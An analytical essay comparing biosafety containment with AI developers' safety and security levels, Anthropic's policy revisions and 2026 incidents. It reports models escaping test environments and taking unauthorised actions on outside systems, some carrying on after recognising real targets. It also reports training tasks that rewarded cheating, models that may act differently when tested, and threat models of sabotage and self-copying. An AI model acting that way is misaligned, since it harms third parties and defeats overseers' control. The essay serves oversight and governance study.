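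Extending the policy to all biohazards could also create new work. NIH's *APHL summary* (2026) describes a discussion with members of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, which represents state and local laboratories, about which of their activities would count as "research". They also discussed the need for federal agencies to coordinate, because these laboratories already face interlocking regulations. A flexible policy may not simplify much for a laboratory that must still comply with several less flexible ones.

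A risk-based approach can also be stricter, as in a separate American policy, dated 20 July 2026, that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy replaced a mainly list-based model with one that can cover any biological agent, depending on the research's possible outcomes. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must evaluate all their life-sciences research, and violations can make them ineligible for funding for up to five years.

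Some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the vague wording of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A list of pathogens is crude, but a researcher can look up whether a microbe is on it. Inspectors face a similar problem when they no longer have fixed levels to check labs against. The comparison is imperfect because the U.S. policy covers which research the government will fund, while WHO's method covers how to do the research safely.

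The policy also restricts collaboration with institutions in countries that do not meet American standards of biosafety and biosecurity oversight. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the head of the relevant funding agency decides which countries meet them. Laboratories abroad that depend on American partners could therefore come under pressure to follow American expectations, even where their own risk assessments support a different approach.

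## Safety levels and security levels for AI models

AI developers have adapted the idea of biosafety levels to models that could help someone cause mass harm, or could cause it themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023 to match safeguards to what a model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which grade a developer's defences by the attackers they can withstand.

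The numbers in RAND's security levels (SLs) and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) do not correspond. For example, RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees as well as criminal gangs, while Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope since May 2025.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the ASLs as "loosely modeled" on the biosafety levels (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Under each level, if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place.

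ASL-1 covered models with little or no risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the general-purpose models of 2023. ASL-3 applied once a model became practically useful for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Anthropic would then need security that non-state attackers could not defeat, and would have to ensure that the public version of the model never gave out the dangerous information, even to experts trying to extract it. ASL-4 would also cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

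At first, "ASL" referred both to models and to their safeguards, as if biologists used one term for both risk groups and biosafety levels. In October 2024, Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards and introduced "capability thresholds" for the model abilities that require those safeguards.

Version 3.0 of the policy behind the ASLs took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps its main features. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the protections it already has, but it no longer defines future levels by a list of controls, which it now considers "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about four kinds of risk:

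- A model could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- A model that developers rely on heavily could sabotage their work, in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could automate research, including AI research, so quickly that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready.

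For the first of these, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous exchanges. For the last, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but does not promise to reach that level by itself.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's levels concern the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that contain its abilities. Somebody who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. RAND's levels are cumulative, like the biosafety levels, and the table gives examples of what each level adds.

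| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Technical measures | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, stronger encryption | Regular training, including on configuration errors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights | Insider-threat programme, manual monitoring of sensitive access |
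| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output | Occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network | Supervised access for everyone, frequent device inspections |

RAND based the levels on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents the measures as benchmarks to adapt, not as a compliance regime. In 2024, it judged that SL5 could not be achieved with existing methods.

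Two newer schemes build on RAND's. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, secure rooms built to US intelligence standards, and tamper-resistant chips. It also sets five grades of staff vetting and requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. BSL-4 scientists have opposed a similar rule for all their work, but the SL5 rule is meant to prevent betrayal rather than accidents.

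Thiergart and colleagues begin with requirements such as buildings, hardware and a workforce because these take years to prepare. This is a better reason for starting with facilities than the ease of inspecting them. Many of the draft's defences against spies would also help against a model that tries to sabotage its developer or copy itself elsewhere, but the draft leaves measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions.

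In July, RAND itself extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five further levels for them. An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so technical controls alone cannot protect it. The main precaution is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

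The two kinds of secret need different protection. Limiting the speed of a connection can slow the theft of a model's weights, but it does almost nothing to protect an insight that fits in an email. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. A connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. If a device physically limits the connection to one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice.

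Developers have a weak commercial reason to pay for the top security level, SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that each extra layer costs much more while most of the benefit goes to society, and argues that SL5 will need government help. A biological laboratory deciding whether to pay for an exhaust filter has much the same incentive. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5.

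### Sorting the safeguards

AI safeguards, like biosafety rules, can be roughly divided into features of the system and things people do. The table's examples come from RAND, the 2024 plans for ASL-3 on Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post about its response to that summer's incidents.

| Purpose | Facility-like | Practice-like |
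|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Isolated network, encryption, output limits | Vetting staff, inspecting devices, approving access |
| Prevent misuse by customers | Classifiers that block dangerous exchanges | Vetting trusted users, responding to new ways around the classifiers |
| Contain a model during tests | Sealed test environment, network filters | Checking the seal before each test, stating what is off limits |
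| Notice problems | Automatic monitors, central logs | Answering alerts, reporting incidents |

Many safeguards combine technology and conduct. Anthropic's 2024 plans list 17 security controls. By a rough count, seven are mostly technical, four are mostly conduct and six are clearly both, though another reader could classify several differently. To access a model's weights, for instance, an employee needs a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Even the heading "physical security" covers only things people do: sweeping the premises for intruders and listening devices, and testing the defences with mock break-ins.

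Software settings are particularly hard to classify. Like a wall, a rule that blocks outgoing network traffic works when nobody is paying attention. But an engineer can remove it by editing a line of text, and may do so several times a day for good reasons. A network test may therefore be out of date within hours, whereas an airflow test can remain informative for months because engineers rarely rebuild the ducts.

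At SL3 in RAND's benchmarks, a company enforces its security policies through code instead of relying on staff to follow them. That makes a practice more like a facility feature, although somebody still has to write the code correctly and control who changes it. At SL4, RAND wants the most critical protections built into hardware rather than trusted to software, because hardware is harder to change by accident. Anthropic's 2024 plans took a different approach and required the security team to review every infrastructure change.

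A barrier can also exist without covering everything it should. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The mistake resembles the case of the safety cabinet that passed inspection with a shipping cover over its filter. Anthropic could truthfully have told an inspector that it had classifiers, so the inspector would have had to ask which conversations they ran on to find the gap.

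### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had exploited a previously unknown flaw. In September OpenAI reported that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had got past another technical barrier, a network filter.

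After the July disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records in response. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The tests measured hacking skills against fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the connection open.

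On this evidence, Anthropic's case points to the importance of practice and OpenAI's to that of a technical barrier. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented the breaches without a stronger barrier, because checking the connection before the tests would have found the fault. Anthropic says it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model probe for weaknesses under supervision, monitor runs as they happen, and phrase restrictions as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of as claims that may be false.

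The check matters because reading records afterwards is a poor substitute for it. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If a reviewer picked 10% of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With a 1% sample, it would be about 6%. Testing the connection once would have revealed the fault immediately, just as stopping a fan reveals a backup that does not start.

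The earliest incident took place in April, about three months before anyone noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office doubted that the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic found them within two days of starting to look, but it started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the incidents.

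The simple contrast between the companies has limits. Anthropic drew it first, in a post that described its own case as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. A month later it gave more weight to the models' behaviour. As well as citing "a failure of operational security", it faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated such severe misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

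The three models behaved differently. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Another considered that possibility but dismissed it. The newest stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Better containment would have stopped all three, while better training might have stopped only some. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

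In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave one of Anthropic's models internet access during a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. No barrier had failed, so neither tighter containment nor a more careful check of the connection would have prevented those actions. The institute's only options were to set clearer limits, watch more closely or test a better-behaved model.

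Anthropic also found problems with how people answered alerts, the same weak point as in Gryphon's model of the fan alarm. In spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some tasks rewarded models for cheating. Its automatic monitors flagged faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use. During a freeze of about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix and put them back only after repairs.

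None of these breaches involved stolen weights. The models stayed on Anthropic's servers and acted through the test environment. RAND's levels grade protection against theft, so a high SL would not by itself have shown that the tests were safe.

### Where the comparison with microbes breaks down

A laboratory usually knows which microbe it will work with and can choose its precautions before a sample arrives. An AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it after at least part of its training. Amodei compared this to a new car that might turn out to have a rocket booster. Developers can test repeatedly during training, as Anthropic planned to, but a weak test will make a model look safer than it is. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

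The tests have since become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second such report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this ability were saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the scores to be very informative. Models may also learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them, whereas a microbe does not influence its own risk classification, even when that classification is wrong.

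Copying is only a partial difference between model weights and microbes, because microbes multiply too. But a thief can copy weights over a network and leave the original untouched, so an inventory would show nothing missing. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. After an outbreak, doctors can isolate patients and vets can cull infected animals, but a developer has no comparable way to recall every copy of its weights. However, weights do not spread by themselves, and somebody has to provide the computers to run them.

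The most important difference between a virus and an AI model is that the model can act on its surroundings. A virus does not look for a way around a filter, so engineers can estimate the fraction that will pass through each of two filters in series and multiply the fractions. That calculation is much less reliable for a model that looks for ways around its safeguards.

Suppose a barrier holds in 99.99% of test runs. Over 141,006 runs, a model would get past it about 14 times. A second, independent barrier that is equally reliable would reduce the expected number to 0.0014. But the second barrier adds little if one wrong setting disables both, or if a model can use the same weakness to get past both. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, though proving that the layers are independent is harder than counting them.

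### The dispute over discretion

Version 3.0 changed Anthropic's commitments as well as the lists of controls. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The newer policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations.

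In two situations, Anthropic must still delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments themselves, in which case it must match their precautions. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy does not require it to.

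Its justification is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the technology advanced, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how close the competitors are and how much worse their precautions would be, which outsiders can't easily check. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to believe that its rivals are close behind.

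In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by changing the policy, Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, but still expects the policy to have some influence on what the company does.

Some of the loosening happened earlier. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with broader standards. In 2023 Amodei had said that Anthropic must rigorously define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 the company dropped its general commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

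Anthropic has changed how it specifies safeguards, much as WHO moved from fixed levels to risk assessment, and both changes leave outsiders with less to check. Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 protections as a minimum, as WHO does with its core requirements.

The conditional promises are different. Under WHO's method, a laboratory cannot accept a high risk on the grounds that a laboratory elsewhere would do the same work less safely. Anthropic's policy allows that kind of reasoning, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report containing it. When the risk from the industry as a whole is high, Anthropic must also publish its reasoning about competitors. These rules make the exception more visible but do not set a risk level above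 which Anthropic must stop.

In place of fixed lists, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of goals for improving its safeguards. It grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

The reports can reveal bad news. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Most of that gap occurred under earlier versions of the policy, whose commitments did not prevent it, so the newer flexibility was not the cause. The report revealed the gap only after it had closed. A specific rule requiring classifiers to cover all conversations, with a regular test, might have revealed it sooner.

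### Whether embedded evaluators could observe practice

Under the current policy, outsiders mostly see documents. Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get a nearly complete report and about 30 days to comment. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. This arrangement has the same weakness as a biosafety audit that covers only paperwork.

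Evaluators who worked inside the company could see more. They could watch how staff set up a test, ask junior engineers which alerts they ignore, or open a harmless connection in a sealed environment to see whether anyone notices. They would also have an advantage over biosafety inspectors because much of the work leaves a digital record. An evaluator could check past decisions, which staff can no longer improve, by picking 300 dismissed alerts at random from last month's logs instead of watching hundreds of procedures for a rare lapse.

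In its review, Anthropic found events from April by reading transcripts in July, whereas no laboratory could re-examine every pipetting step from the previous spring. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff and by models. An evaluator would have to check the AI search as well as the logs, because a model helping to monitor other models might make mistakes or hide things.

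An evaluator would still miss some of what staff do. The July incidents took place in an outside company's test environment, so an evaluator at Anthropic's offices might have missed the misunderstanding unless the job also covered partners. Conversations between staff may leave no record. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with how people follow a procedure may still miss a dangerous model, as Anthropic's own checks before release did.

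Giving embedded evaluators access to the weights also conflicts with security. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, and each evaluator with that access would add to the number. Evaluators could do much of their work without it, since they don't need a copy of the weights to read logs, alerts and test configurations. At SL5 they would probably need the same vetting as employees, which could take a long time and give the company a say in who passes.

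Independence may be the hardest condition to keep. Anthropic bars external reviewers from having financial interests in the company or close personal ties with its staff, and it warns against choosing teams whose income depends entirely on AI companies. Even without such ties, an evaluator who works in a company's office every day may come to share its assumptions. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though companies might object that evaluators could take secrets to their rivals.

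Evaluators would also need some power to act on what they find. Anthropic lets external reviewers publish criticism, subject to confidentiality, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether development goes ahead. A biosafety regulator can suspend a laboratory's work, as the CDC did at Fort Detrick. An embedded evaluator without a regulator's backing could report that staff were ignoring alerts, but could not make the company stop work until staff responded to them.
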